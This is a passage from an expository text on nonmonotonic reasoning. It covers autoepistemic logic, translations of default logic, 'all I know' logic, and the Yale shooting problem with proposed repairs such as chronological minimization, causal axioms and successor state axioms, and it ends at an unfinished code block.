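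Self-support also explains what went wrong with McDermott's use of S5. In his scheme, E must be the set of everything that follows in the chosen modal logic from the premises together with ¬Bq for each q that is not in E. Two of the principles of S5 are Bp → p and ¬Bp → B¬Bp. Suppose that E is consistent and contains p. Then it contains Bp and so lacks ¬Bp, which lets us add ¬B¬Bp. Bp follows from this by the second principle, and p follows from Bp by the first. Every belief therefore supports itself, so any consistent set that contains the premises and satisfies Stalnaker's conditions is acceptable. A new premise can eliminate some of these sets but can't create any, so anything that was in all of them before is in all that remain.

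Brewka and colleagues note that Moore's logic is the same scheme with a weaker modal logic, KD45, if we ignore inconsistent expansions. KD45 doesn't include the principle that whatever the agent believes is true. Without that principle, beliefs don't automatically support themselves, but a premise like the secretary's can still make a particular belief do so.

### Translating defaults into beliefs

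In 1988 Kurt Konolige proposed a translation from default logic into Moore's logic. He replaced each default α : β₁, …, βₙ / γ with the formula

> Bα ∧ ¬B¬β₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬B¬βₙ → γ

For Tweety, the premises become

> bird
>
> B bird ∧ ¬B¬flies → flies

We have to guess B bird, because "bird" is a premise. If we also guess ¬B¬flies, we can derive "flies" but not ¬flies, so the guess passes. If we guess B¬flies instead, it fails because we can't derive ¬flies. So there is only one stable expansion, and Tweety flies in it. If we add that she is a penguin and that penguins don't fly, we can derive ¬flies, so only the guess B¬flies passes and the rule no longer applies. Reiter's default logic gives the same results.

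The two logics can disagree when defaults form a circle. Suppose that if Carol is in the office, her car is normally in the car park, and that if her car is in the car park, she is normally in the office:

> office : car / car
>
> car : office / office

If we know nothing about where Carol is today, neither default applies in Reiter's logic. The translation is

> B office ∧ ¬B¬car → car
>
> B car ∧ ¬B¬office → office

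One stable expansion of these premises contains neither "office" nor "car". But if we guess that we believe both, and that we believe neither of their negations, we can derive both. So there is another expansion, in which Carol is in the office because her car is there and her car is there because she is. The same problem arose in Clark's completion with the flights between Oslo and Bergen.

In Reiter's definition, we test only the justifications against our guess and have to derive the prerequisite. In Moore's, we test both against the guess, so a guess can supply the prerequisite.

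Denecker and colleagues show that we can correct this without changing Konolige's formulas. We use the guess only to decide what we *don't* believe. We start by believing only logical truths, and we count Bα as true only after deriving α. In Carol's case we never derive "office" or "car", so we reject the second expansion. Denecker and colleagues call the belief sets that pass this test *stable extensions*, and they prove that the stable extensions of Konolige's translation are exactly the extensions of the original default theory.

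If we keep Moore's definition, no equally simple translation works. In 1995 Georg Gottlob found a correct translation of default logic into Moore's logic, but he also proved that no correct translation is *modular*. A modular translation would let us translate the defaults once and then add whatever facts we had.

Suppose some set of belief formulas, with no new vocabulary, correctly translated the two defaults about Carol and her car whatever the facts were. If the only fact is that Carol is in the office, these formulas must give an expansion E in which her car is also in the car park. If the only fact is that her car is in the car park, they must give the same E, because the sentences without B in an expansion determine all the others. So, given what E contains about our own beliefs, we can derive "car" from "office" and "office" from "car".

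Suppose we now know only that Carol is in the office *or* her car is in the car park. We can derive both claims by cases, so E is also an expansion of this theory. But in Reiter's logic we have established neither prerequisite, so neither default applies and no extension contains both conclusions.

One could take Gottlob's result to mean that the two logics are fundamentally different. Denecker and colleagues think that they are different readings of the same formulas. They identify corresponding definitions in three formalisms:

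| What we may guess | Logic programs | Default logic | Belief formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| both what we believe and what we don't | models of Clark's completion | "weak" extensions | Moore's stable expansions |
| only what we don't believe | stable models | Reiter's extensions | stable extensions |
| nothing | well-founded semantics | well-founded extension | well-founded extension |

Konolige's translation is correct within each row. It seemed to fail because people were comparing Reiter's extensions with Moore's expansions, which are in different rows. I find this explanation persuasive, because Gottlob's proof relies on Moore's definition of an expansion, not just on the formulas. Denecker and colleagues advise writing theories for which the last two rows agree. This happens whenever the well-founded extension leaves nothing undecided, and then there is only one belief set.

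### Is default logic about what is typical?

Denecker and colleagues also argue that Reiter's logic was about the reasoner's own beliefs from the start. Reiter took "most birds can fly" to mean that if x is a bird and we have no information to the contrary, we should infer that x can fly. These are different claims. If 95% of birds fly but there is one flightless bird we haven't heard of, then most birds fly, but it is false that every bird flies unless we have information to the contrary. If few birds fly but we have a complete list of the flightless ones, the first claim is false and the second is true.

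They show a possible drawback of this difference with an example about hair colour. Most Swedes are blond, most Japanese people have black hair, and all we know about Boris is that he is either Swedish or Japanese. It seems reasonable to conclude that his hair is blond or black. In Reiter's logic we can't, because we know neither that he is Swedish nor that he is Japanese. We would have to write a third default for people who are one or the other.

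Denecker and colleagues claim that the same conclusion is out of reach in the logics of McDermott and Doyle and of Moore, but this depends on how we write the rules. Konolige's translation requires us to *believe* that Boris is Swedish. McDermott and Doyle's own rule about birds puts no operator in front of the prerequisite, and the corresponding rules for Boris would be

> swedish ∧ ¬B¬blond → blond
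>
> japanese ∧ ¬B¬black → black

We don't believe that Boris's hair isn't blond, and we don't believe that it isn't black, so ordinary reasoning by cases gives "blond or black". If we learn that his hair is black, it is also reasonable to conclude that he is probably Japanese, but we can't derive this from either version of the rules.

Reiter's notation works better when information is left out deliberately. In one example, an airport customs database records a passenger's nationality only if the passenger is not American. A default that any passenger without a recorded nationality is American would be right even if most passengers were foreign, because it describes how people use the database.

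Reiter's default logic is a logic of defaults if a default is a rule that we may apply as long as nothing we know contradicts it. The slogan that it is "not a logic of defaults" is true only if a default is a statement that most A's are B's. The distinction matters when we try to find out why a conclusion was wrong. Suppose we concluded that Tweety flies, but Tweety is a penguin that we had no record of. "Most birds fly" is still true, and we may want to leave it alone. But if we assumed that we would know about any flightless bird, that assumption was false, and we should look for others that we have missed.

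### "Not" as "not believed"

The belief operator also gives a simple reading of negation as failure. In work that led to stable models, Gelfond read "not c" in a logic program as "I don't believe c". The rule a ← b, not c then becomes

> b ∧ ¬Bc → a

The dangerous rule for the railway crossing becomes ¬B train → cross. This form makes it clear that a driver following the rule would cross whenever he doesn't believe a train is coming.

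Under this translation, the stable expansions match the program's stable models. Moore's definition is strict enough here because this translation, unlike Konolige's, puts no B in front of b. The rules that connect Oslo and Bergen become ordinary implications, so we can't derive that a traveller reaches either city by assuming we believe she reaches the other.

When we fail to derive that there is a flight from Vancouver to Toulouse, the expansion contains only that we don't believe there is one. To conclude that there isn't one, we need a further premise:

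> direct(vancouver, toulouse) → B direct(vancouver, toulouse)

This has the same form as Moore's premise about his brother. The closed-world assumption amounts to accepting such a premise for every possible entry in the table.

### All I know

The inference about Toulouse also assumes that the agent has no information beyond the listed premises. Moore built this assumption into the definition of an expansion, and in 1990 Hector Levesque showed how to write it as a sentence. If α is the conjunction of the premises, Oα means "α is all I know".

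We can define O using the possible worlds, or complete descriptions of how things might be, that an agent's beliefs leave open. The agent believes α if α is true in all of these worlds. For α to be *all* she knows, she must also leave open every world in which α is true, because excluding any of them would require knowing something more than α. When α contains B, we evaluate α using her actual beliefs. The belief sets that satisfy Oα are then exactly Moore's stable expansions of α.

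Write "rule" for Konolige's formula about Tweety. In Levesque's logic the following sentence is valid:

> O(bird ∧ rule) → B flies

The logic itself is monotonic. When we learn that Tweety is a penguin, the sentence "all I know is that Tweety is a bird, together with the rule" becomes false, and we replace it with a longer one, just as we replaced the completion of the flight table when we added a flight.

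"All I know" is less clear than it sounds, however. Since O agrees with Moore's definition, it also allows beliefs that support themselves. And if the agent's only premise is Bp, "I believe p", her theory has no stable expansion, because p doesn't follow from the fact that she believes it. But Denecker and colleagues see no obvious reason why she couldn't believe only p and its consequences, and a 1984 logic by Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses allows this state of belief.

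"The table is all I know about flights" does not mean "the table lists all the flights", though the two are easy to confuse. A clerk on her first day could truthfully say the first without knowing whether the second is true. If the table shows no flight to Toulouse, the first lets her conclude only that she doesn't know of one. To tell a traveller that there isn't one, she also needs a reason to think that she would know if there were.

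## Why did the first formalisms fail on the Yale shooting problem?

Default logic, circumscription and autoepistemic logic can all give the right answer about Tweety, but Tweety is a very small test. *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) complained that logicians had studied the technical properties of these systems, while people with practical problems used defaults intuitively and hoped the logic would eventually support them. Hardly anyone had written down a practical problem and checked what followed from it. Most researchers expected nonmonotonic logic to solve the frame problem, so Hanks and McDermott wrote the obvious axioms for a very short story.

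A person is alive when someone loads a gun. Some time passes, and then someone fires the gun at the person. We naturally assume that the gun is still loaded when it is fired, and conclude that the person dies. This conclusion does not follow in any of the logics that Hanks and McDermott examined. Both worked at Yale, and the example became famous as the Yale shooting problem.

### The story in four axioms

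A *situation* is a period of time during which no fact changes, and an *event* leads from one situation to the next. We write holds(f, s) for "fact f is true in situation s", and result(e, s) for the situation we get if event e happens in s. (These names are clearer than the ones in the paper.) The story begins in S₀ and continues through three more situations:

> S₁ = result(load, S₀)
>
> S₂ = result(wait, S₁)
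>
> S₃ = result(shoot, S₂)

The axioms are

> (1) holds(alive, S₀)
>
> (2) ∀s holds(loaded, result(load, s))
>
> (3) ∀s (holds(loaded, s) → ab(alive, shoot, s) ∧ holds(dead, result(shoot, s)))
>
> (4) ∀f ∀e ∀s (holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, e, s) → holds(f, result(e, s)))

ab(f, e, s) means that something about event e in situation s is abnormal for fact f, so we can't rely on f still being true afterwards. Under Axiom 4, a fact that is true before an event stays true afterwards unless the event is abnormal for that fact. McCarthy had proposed this axiom, together with minimizing ab, as a solution to the frame problem. Axiom 3 is the exception for someone shot with a loaded gun. There is no axiom about waiting, because waiting isn't supposed to change anything. We also assume that nobody is both alive and dead.

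Classical logic lets us derive that the person is alive in S₀ and that the gun is loaded in S₁, but not whether either fact still holds after the next event. Minimizing ab was meant to let us derive that too.

### Two minimal models

We can't avoid abnormality altogether. Either the gun is loaded in S₂ or it isn't. If it is, axiom 3 gives us ab(alive, shoot, S₂). If it isn't, it was loaded in S₁ and stopped being loaded during the wait, so axiom 4 gives us ab(loaded, wait, S₁). (A footnote in the 1986 paper argues instead from whether the person is alive in S₂. This doesn't quite work, because axiom 3 requires a loaded gun.)

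We build the intended model by starting at S₀ and working forwards, assuming at each step that the event is normal unless the axioms imply otherwise. The gun stays loaded during the wait, and we reach an abnormality only at the shot.

We can also start at the end and first assume that the shot is normal for "alive", or ¬ab(alive, shoot, S₂). By axiom 3, the gun can't be loaded in S₂. But axiom 2 implies that it was loaded in S₁, so by axiom 4 the wait must have been abnormal for "loaded". Everything else can be normal, and the person is still alive at the end.

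| Situation | Intended model | Unintended model |
|---|---|---|
| S₀, at the start | alive (axiom 1) | alive (axiom 1) |
| S₁, after loading | loaded (axiom 2); still alive, since we assume ¬ab(alive, load, S₀) | the same |
| S₂, after waiting | still alive; still loaded, since we assume ¬ab(loaded, wait, S₁) | still alive; no longer loaded, since a loaded gun would make the shot abnormal |
| S₃, after the shot | dead (axiom 3) | still alive, since we assume ¬ab(alive, shoot, S₂) |
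| What is abnormal | ab(alive, shoot, S₂) | ab(loaded, wait, S₁) |

The last row lists only the abnormalities of events that happen in the story. Axiom 3 also implies ab(alive, shoot, S₁), because the gun is loaded in S₁ and a shot would be fatal, although nobody fires in that situation.

Circumscription prefers one model to another only if the first model's abnormal things are a proper subset of the second's. In one of these models the person stops being alive, and in the other the gun stops being loaded. Each model therefore has an abnormality that the other lacks, so neither is smaller and both are minimal. Counting wouldn't help either, since each has one abnormality in the story. Mott describes the idea behind axiom 4 as the principle that nothing changes unless it has to, which Bertrand Russell once called "cosmic laziness". Both models follow this principle equally well.

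We can therefore conclude only what is true in both models. The person is alive and the gun is loaded in S₁, and the person is still alive in S₂. About S₃ we can conclude only statements such as "the person is alive or dead". This is more than classical logic gives us, but much less than the authors intended.

The unintended model could describe what happened, since somebody might have taken out the bullets. But the story doesn't mention this, and the persistence axiom was meant to let us ignore changes that the story doesn't mention.

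### Does it depend on the logic?

In Reiter's default logic, we keep the four axioms as facts and replace minimization with a normal default for every fact, event and situation:

> true : ¬ab(f, e, s) / ¬ab(f, e, s)

If we first apply the default that the wait is normal for "loaded", we can derive that the gun is loaded in S₂, and therefore ab(alive, shoot, S₂). This blocks the default that the shot is normal for "alive". If we apply the default for "alive" first, we can derive ab(loaded, wait, S₁), which blocks the default for "loaded". So there is one extension in which the person dies and another in which the person lives.

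Reiter saw default reasoning as choosing one extension and reasoning within it until new information forces a change. On this view, the logic does provide the intended conclusion in one extension, and its opposite in the other. Hanks and McDermott answered that default logic gives us no way to single out the extension we want, so they used skeptical inference. I think they were right to do so here, because someone who chose the other extension would confidently believe that the person survived, and nothing in the theory would count against her choice.

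They also report that the problem arises in McDermott's modal logic, where the theory has the same two fixed points. The 1986 paper does not work through the proof but refers to a longer report from 1985. In that report, they replaced situations with a simplified version of McDermott's logic of time and found the same problem in all three nonmonotonic logics.

A reviewer of *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987), the revised journal version of the paper, disagreed and blamed the unwanted model on the lack of a precise definition of a situation. Suppose a situation is just a combination of facts, such as "alive and loaded", so that situations with the same facts are the same situation. If waiting changes nothing, S₂ is S₁. We already know that ab(alive, shoot, S₁) holds whether or not anyone fires. If the gun became unloaded, that would therefore add an abnormality without removing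 one, so the person dies.

This shows that the result depends on more than the four axioms. But it also changes the problem, because the situations in the 1986 paper are intervals of time, and two different intervals can share every listed fact. That difference may matter. Hanks and McDermott mention that if several years had passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume the gun was no longer loaded. With the reviewer's definition, we would need more facts to distinguish a gun loaded a minute ago from one loaded ten years ago.

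The reviewer also found mistakes in the paper. For example, its definition of an extension wrongly allows unsupported beliefs. But default logic still fails on the shooting problem, because both extensions also satisfy Reiter's own definition.

### How one default conflicts with itself

Hanks and McDermott were surprised to find several extensions. In the familiar examples, such as Nixon's pacifism, two different defaults have contradictory conclusions. The shooting theory has only one default, which only lets us assume that something is normal, but instances of it at different times can conflict. If waiting is normal for the gun, then the shot is abnormal for the person, and if the shot is normal for the person, then waiting was abnormal for the gun. We get the intended model by applying the default to the earliest events first, and the other model by starting with the latest.

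McCarthy (1986), in *Logic in AI*, a draft reply to McDermott, discusses a simpler example that Lifschitz had found. Someone tries to put block A onto block B, and then tries to put B onto block C. This normally works, but nobody can move a block that has another on top of it. Let a₁ and a₂ mean that the first and second attempts succeed:

> ¬ab₁ → a₁
>
> a₁ → ¬a₂
>
> ¬ab₂ → a₂

We expect the first attempt to succeed and so prevent the second. But in another minimal model, the first attempt fails for no apparent reason and the second succeeds. McCarthy noticed that a₁ → ¬a₂ is equivalent to ¬a₁ ∨ ¬a₂, so exchanging the subscripts 1 and 2 throughout leaves the theory unchanged. If we treat the axioms only as logical sentences and minimize both abnormalities together, we have no basis for preferring either model. We know that the first attempt comes before the second and that its success is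 a reason for the second to fail, but the axioms don't contain this information.

The shooting axioms do contain the order of events, since S₂ is defined as the result of waiting in S₁. But circumscription compares models only by which combinations of fact, event and situation are abnormal, not by when the abnormalities occur.

Hanks and McDermott concluded that the existing logics could not express a preference for earlier normality. Prioritized circumscription ranks whole predicates, but this theory has only one abnormality predicate, and we would need to rank its individual instances. Reiter's defaults and McDermott and Doyle's operator M don't let us choose which instance to apply first. Hanks and McDermott call these logics "inherently incapable" of representing this kind of reasoning, which is too strong if it means that no choice of axioms would work. A failure with one natural set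 of axioms doesn't prove that claim, and the reviewer called it unproved. Hanks and McDermott also discuss proposals by Yoav Shoham and Lifschitz for new logics that could take the order of time into account.

### What is the logic for?

Their second conclusion would apply even to a logic that gave the right answer. Circumscription was attractive because one simple addition to classical logic, the same for every subject, was supposed to minimize predicates in the right way. If we now have to add a preference for earlier normality, we must already have decided on other grounds which conclusions we want, and other subjects would need other preferences. The preference for earlier normality is then the real theory of how to reason about time, and writing it as an axiom of second-order logic adds little.

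Hanks and McDermott would have taken a different view if the axiom had led to correct conclusions that nobody had foreseen. They said that working out what follows from circumscribing a large theory is very hard in practice, and that the result may not be what the author intended. They thought such axioms usually ended up as "hopefully harmless decorations to the actual theory".

This seems right about where the preference comes from, but unfair to the logic. By writing "facts survive events unless abnormal" formally and deriving its consequences, Hanks and McDermott discovered that it doesn't rule out the gun becoming unloaded. It sounds as though it does, and McCarthy and others had taken it that way.

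McDermott went further in *A critique of pure reason* (1987), which he wrote alone. He attacked *logicism*, the project of writing down commonsense knowledge in logic before writing the programs that use it. Hayes had called for an all-out effort of this kind in 1978, and his call had inspired a small community of researchers. McDermott had helped to invent nonmonotonic logic, and McCarthy called the article a "recantation".

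Logicism depends on the assumption that a program can get from the facts to useful conclusions largely by deduction. McDermott objected that "very few interesting inferences are deductions". One of his examples was working out whether a paper clip could serve as a key chain, which involves knowledge of shapes, sizes and how wire bends. He considered six defences of logicism and rejected them all. One was that nonmonotonic logic could supply the inferences that deduction leaves out, and the shooting problem counted against it. Another was that logicists could add a higher-level theory about how to use the facts. McDermott answered that "we might as well admit that we are programming after all" if such theories can be arbitrarily powerful.

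### The replies

McCarthy's *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) point out that formalized nonmonotonic reasoning was less than ten years old. Since McDermott wrote his article, McCarthy's group had produced two new formalisms that gave earlier events priority and solved what McCarthy called the "Fred's death" problem. McCarthy wrote that McDermott might find a harder problem, but the logicists would keep working. He thought the only way to beat them was to find something much better that wasn't "just logic in disguise".

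Solving the problem in a few months is a good answer to the charge that logic can't express the preference. It is less of an answer to the charge that the right conclusion comes mainly from the preference, because somebody still had to decide that earlier events come first. McCarthy wasn't fully satisfied either, and in his draft he called temporal priority a possible "temporary expedient", since we sometimes reason from the present to the past.

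*Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), an unsigned note in his files, takes up McDermott's claim about deduction. It argues that we should ask which inferences we can usefully carry out as deductions, rather than which ones *are* deductions. Someone who has never studied geometry may just see that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles, though this can also be proved. Recognizing that a program tests for prime numbers became a deduction only after people had invented a formal semantics for the programming language, and commonsense physics may need many years of similar work. This is a reasonable defence of the project as a whole, but the shooting problem is a harder case because its axioms and semantics already existed and gave the wrong result.

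Jon Doyle, McDermott's former co-author, largely agreed with his criticisms in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987), but thought McDermott had given up too much. Doyle argued that reasoning is something an agent does, so we should judge an inference by whether it is rational for the agent to make it. A default is then a preference for making a particular assumption. This fits the shooting problem well, since we do prefer to assume that the gun stays loaded, and the preference no longer looks like an awkward addition to the logic. But Doyle's view doesn't explain why we have that preference and not the opposite one.

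Hewitt (1986) thought McDermott hadn't gone far enough. In *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, he objected that the six defences deal only with conclusions that deduction fails to reach, when the deeper problem is that knowledge from many sources is inconsistent. One theory may imply that a nuclear plant is safe and another that it isn't, and deduction can't decide between them. The shooting problem is different because its axioms are consistent and could all come from one author.

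Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, wanted to use logic for a more limited purpose. They considered it a poor way to find a line of reasoning, but a good way to show people the assumptions and steps behind a conclusion. In the shooting story, if we add the assumption ¬ab(loaded, wait, S₁), we can derive that the person dies using only classical logic, and anyone who suspects that somebody unloaded the gun can see which assumption to reject. Someone who believes that the person survived can give an equally correct derivation from ¬ab(alive, shoot, S₂). Checking the steps won't settle who is right, because they disagree only about what to assume.

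## What repaired the Yale shooting problem, and what did each repair cost?

To prefer the intended model, a theory needs a reason to assume that the wait was normal, even though this makes the shot abnormal. Researchers quickly proposed many repairs. By 1989, according to Baker and Ginsberg's *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, further analysis ("most of it over coffee tables") had found technical flaws in most of them. All the repairs below give the right answer for the original story, in which the victim is now usually called Fred, so we need other stories to tell them apart.

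### Preferring late changes

Hanks had written a program that worked forwards in time to decide which facts persist, and it correctly concluded that the victim dies. Kautz, in *The Logic of Persistence* (1986), turned this procedure into a definition of when one model is better than another. A fact is *clipped* at the moment it becomes false. Model M is at least as good as model N if every clipping in M also occurs in N or comes later than some clipping that occurs only in N. If M is strictly better, the two models are the same up to some moment, at which N has all of M's clippings and at least one more.

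In the shooting story, the intended and unintended models agree until the wait. The gun then becomes unloaded in the unintended model, while no fact stops being true in the intended one. The intended model is therefore better, and Fred's later death doesn't count against it.

Shoham proposed the same kind of preference, called *chronological minimization*. In *Chronological Ignorance* (1986), he applied it to knowledge, preferring models in which as little as possible is known for as long as possible.

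Lifschitz's *pointwise circumscription* reaches the result in another way. Under ordinary circumscription, a model isn't minimal if we could make a predicate true of fewer things overall. Under pointwise circumscription, it isn't minimal if we could remove one particular thing from the predicate, and we specify which other facts may change when we do. For the shooting story, we allow only later facts to change. The unintended model isn't minimal, because we can make the wait normal by changing whether the gun is loaded in S₂ and whether Fred dies, which are both later facts. In the intended model, we can't make the shot normal, because the axioms would require the gun to be unloaded beforehand, and we can't change that earlier fact.

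Both methods replace "nothing else happened" with "nothing happens before it has to". Whoever designs the logic or writes the circumscription policy states this preference once, and the person telling the story adds nothing. The preference can still be written as a sentence. Kautz gave a second-order formula for his version, and McCarthy offered one for Shoham's in *Comments on Shoham thesis draft* (1986).

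Kautz also found a counterexample to his own method. In it, he parks his car in the morning and later sees from his office window that it has gone. Because the method delays every change as long as possible, it implies that the car disappeared just before he looked. He calls this "clearly an unreasonable inference", because a thief could equally well have taken it five minutes after he parked. If we know only that the car will disappear eventually, we can always delay the theft a little longer, so there is no minimal model.

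Baker and Ginsberg describe another failure, the murder mystery. Fred is alive, someone fires a gun at him and then waits, and afterwards Fred is dead. We don't know whether the gun was loaded, but we would naturally infer that it was. Chronological minimization instead prefers the model in which the shot does nothing and Fred dies for no reason during the wait. Preferring *early* changes makes Fred die at the shot, but still allows the gun to have been unloaded and his death to have been abnormal.

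Baker and Ginsberg thought that a preference for late changes could work for predictions, but a story by Erik Sandewall shows that it can fail there too. Fred is a turkey who may be deaf. If he can hear, he hides when someone loads the gun, and the shot kills him only if he isn't hiding. We should conclude only that he ends up either deaf and dead, or able to hear and alive. But hiding is an early change, and a deaf turkey doesn't hide. *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite* (Schubert 1994) explains that Kautz's method therefore prefers the models in which Fred is deaf, and concludes that he dies.

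Kautz thought that temporal order often works because it reflects the order of physical causes, and that a proper solution would require a richer theory of causation.

### Changing what may vary

Andrew Baker kept ordinary circumscription but changed its policy to let the result function vary. In the original theory, this function was fixed, so the wait led to the same object S₂ in both models, and the models differed in which facts were true there. When the function varies, models can differ in which situation the wait leads to.

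Suppose the wait leads to a situation in which the gun is unloaded. If there is another situation in which Fred is alive and the gun is still loaded, we can redirect the wait to that one. This makes the wait normal and adds no abnormality, because a shot in the second situation would have been fatal whether or not any action led there. The unintended model is therefore not minimal. Hanks and McDermott's reviewer proposed something close to this, treating situations that share the same facts as identical.

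We can have the wait lead to a different situation only if that situation exists. Baker therefore added an axiom that every consistent combination of facts holds in some situation, even if nothing in the story leads to it. The axiom also rules out an unwanted model in which Fred dies while someone is loading the gun. In Baker and Ginsberg's version of the theory, a shot is abnormal only if it changes something. Without the axiom, Fred's death during the loading could mean that he is never alive in a situation with a loaded gun, and no shot would have to be abnormal. But the axiom guarantees a situation in which Fred is alive and the gun is loaded. A shot there would kill him, so having him die during the loading adds an abnormality without removing the shot's.

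Baker and Ginsberg's own solution develops this idea without varying the function. They attach abnormality to *states*, such as "alive and loaded", rather than to the situations in which those facts hold. This solves the murder mystery. If the gun was unloaded, either shooting or waiting must be abnormal in the state "alive and unloaded". If it was loaded, only shooting in the state "alive and loaded" must be abnormal, and we can't avoid that abnormality anyway.

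We can try the same method on the stolen car. Suppose Kautz waits twice and then finds the car gone. Whichever wait it disappeared in, the abnormality is the same, waiting in the state "car parked", so we correctly conclude only that the car disappeared during one of the waits. But we have now accepted that waiting is abnormal in that state. If he gets the car back and parks it again, and we describe the state the same way, we can't conclude that it will still be there after one more wait.

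Baker and Ginsberg acknowledge that their method requires a list of facts that completely describes each situation, which is fairly restrictive. The existence axiom also can't require a situation for every description. In their example with three blocks, no two blocks can be in the same place, so a description that puts them there would lead to a contradiction. They add a predicate for inconsistent descriptions and minimize it first, then minimize the cases in which an attempted action fails, and finally minimize changes. If they minimized changes before failures, they could avoid all change by assuming that every attempt to move a block fails.

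The assumption that nothing else happened now comes from the list of facts, the existence axiom and the order of minimization together, and whoever writes the theory has to supply all three. A reader who looks only at the axioms about guns or blocks would miss this assumption.

### Writing down what causes what

Lifschitz's other repair changes the axioms, so that they describe what each event can cause:

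> causes(load, loaded, true)
>
> causes(shoot, alive, false)

We accept "shooting causes death" as a general statement, and a separate statement makes a loaded gun a precondition for the shot to have its effect. Another axiom allows a fact to change only when an event causes the change. We then minimize "causes", so events cause only what the axioms require. No axiom requires waiting to cause anything, so the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. Letting him survive would not avoid an abnormality, because we accept that shooting causes death whether or not this particular shot kills him.

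This also solves the murder mystery, since we would need a new causal law to explain how Fred died if the gun was unloaded. The stolen car problem remains. In the simplest version, the only way to explain the car's absence after two waits is a law that waiting makes a parked car disappear. That law applies to every wait, so we have to conclude that the car disappeared during the first one, whereas Kautz's method put the theft as late as possible.

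Baker and Ginsberg found a problem with indirect effects. Suppose we add a fact "dead" and an axiom that Fred is dead if and only if he isn't alive. We want to infer that shooting causes him to be dead. But if the gun starts out unloaded, there is another minimal model in which *loading* it kills him. In that model he is already dead when we shoot, so we don't need a law that shooting causes "dead". We could write that law ourselves, but we would then have to foresee every indirect effect. In 1989, Baker and Ginsberg considered none of the proposed remedies completely satisfactory.

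Hanks and McDermott also objected that these causal axioms were not natural, when nonmonotonic logic was supposed to let us write natural statements such as "facts persist unless something is abnormal". This is the weaker objection, because "loading causes the gun to be loaded" is at least as easy to understand as an abnormality predicate with three arguments.

### Listing every possible explanation

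Instead of minimizing causes, we can write down everything that could explain a change. Schubert calls such a statement an *explanation closure* axiom, and credits Andrew Haas with first seeing its use for the frame problem. For example, a gun stops being loaded only if someone fires or unloads it. Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, combined such statements with the effects of actions into *successor state axioms*. For the shooting story we can write

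> holds(loaded, result(e, s)) ↔ e = load ∨ (holds(loaded, s) ∧ e ≠ shoot ∧ e ≠ unload)
>
> holds(alive, result(e, s)) ↔ holds(alive, s) ∧ ¬(e = shoot ∧ holds(loaded, s))

If we add that the events are all different, the rest follows by classical logic. The gun is loaded in S₁ because the last event was "load". It is still loaded in S₂ because "wait" is neither "shoot" nor "unload". Fred is alive in S₂ because nobody has shot him yet, so by the second axiom he is not alive in S₃.

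As with Clark's completion, the nonmonotonic step comes earlier, when we turn a list of known effects into an "if and only if" statement. Reiter's step depends on the *completeness assumption* that the list includes every way the fact can change.

Without successor state axioms, M actions and N properties would require almost M × N laws about what stays the same (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Frame Problem*). Reiter needs one such axiom for each property, although it has to mention every action that affects that property. But having fewer axioms doesn't necessarily mean less computation, because we may still have to apply an axiom at every step to find out that a fact hasn't changed. Thielscher's *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (1999) distinguishes this *inferential* frame problem from the *representational* one, which successor state axioms solve.

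The murder mystery can now be solved by simple deduction. Fred was alive at the start and dead at the end, only a shot from a loaded gun can kill him, and there was only one shot, so the gun was loaded.

In the stolen car problem, "nothing else happened" combines two assumptions. The first is that only a theft can remove a car, which we state in the successor state axiom. The second is that no theft occurred, which is built into the notation, because result(wait, result(wait, S₀)) contains two waits and no other event. *KR & R* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) accordingly lists hidden outside actions among the things this version of the situation calculus can't represent. Under both assumptions, the observation that the car is gone contradicts the axioms.

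Schubert avoids this by using a logic in which moments of time exist independently of events. He then has to state separately which events occurred. In the shooting story, he writes that Joe loaded the gun from time 4 to time 6, fired from time 10 to time 12, and did nothing else. He can limit such a statement to particular people, places, times or kinds of action, so he doesn't need to know everything that happened in the world.

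In Sandewall's version of the stolen car, I leave my car in the garage on two successive nights, and it is gone by the following evening. Schubert assumes that the car can disappear only while I leave it overnight, and that I did so only on those two nights. It must therefore have disappeared on one of them, but the assumptions don't determine which. He doesn't strengthen the first assumption to "if and only if", because then a car left overnight would always disappear. This is one of his reasons for keeping explanations separate from effects.

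Critics complain that explanation closure axioms need revising whenever we add detail. For example, we might write an axiom that a wall changes colour only if someone paints or wallpapers it, then have to revise it to cover tiling, panelling and decay. Schubert replies that effect axioms have the same problem, since painting a wall doesn't change its colour if the paint has dried out or somebody interferes. This is a fair answer, but it leaves both kinds of axiom open to the qualification problem.

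A car won't start if there is a potato in its tailpipe. We want to assume that there usually isn't one, but classical logic has no way to write "usually", so Schubert can't avoid the uncertainty. He can either assume outright that the tailpipe is clear and that nobody blocks it, or use a probability. If the tailpipe is clear more than 99% of the time, he calculates a probability of more than 99% that the car will start.

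### Rules that work in one direction

Reiter had proposed a default for persistence in 1980:

> holds(f, s) : holds(f, result(e, s)) / holds(f, result(e, s))

Lifschitz points out in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* (2015) that Hanks and McDermott never tested the frame default. They used defaults only to minimize abnormality.

Reiter's default doesn't solve the problem by itself. If we keep the classical axiom that a shot from a loaded gun kills Fred, we can first use the default to conclude that he is still alive in S₃. We can then reason backwards through the axiom to an unloaded gun in S₂, so there is again an extension in which Fred survives.

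Paul Morris blocked the backward step with a default that isn't normal:

> holds(f, s) : ¬ab(f, e, s) / holds(f, result(e, s))

The gun is loaded in S₁, so we may conclude that it is still loaded in S₂ unless we can derive ab(loaded, wait, S₁). In the original theory, we could derive this abnormality if the gun was unloaded in S₂. But persistence is now a rule, not an implication, so we can't apply it in reverse. Nothing else implies that the wait was abnormal. The gun therefore stays loaded, and Fred dies in the only extension.

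This solution breaks down if we learn that Fred survived. We can then infer that the gun wasn't loaded in S₂, but not that the wait was abnormal. The default therefore still applies and implies that the gun was loaded, so the theory has no extension. Morris recognized this problem in a later paper, *Stable Closures, Defeasible Logic and Contradiction Tolerant Reasoning* (1988), and proposed a new definition of a reasonable set of beliefs. His definition revises old conclusions that conflict with new information, much as a truth maintenance system (a program that records the reasons for its beliefs) traces a contradiction back to an assumption and withdraws it.

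The other option is to keep Reiter's default and make the effects one-way rules too. Logic programs have this form already. Using numbers for times, we can write

```
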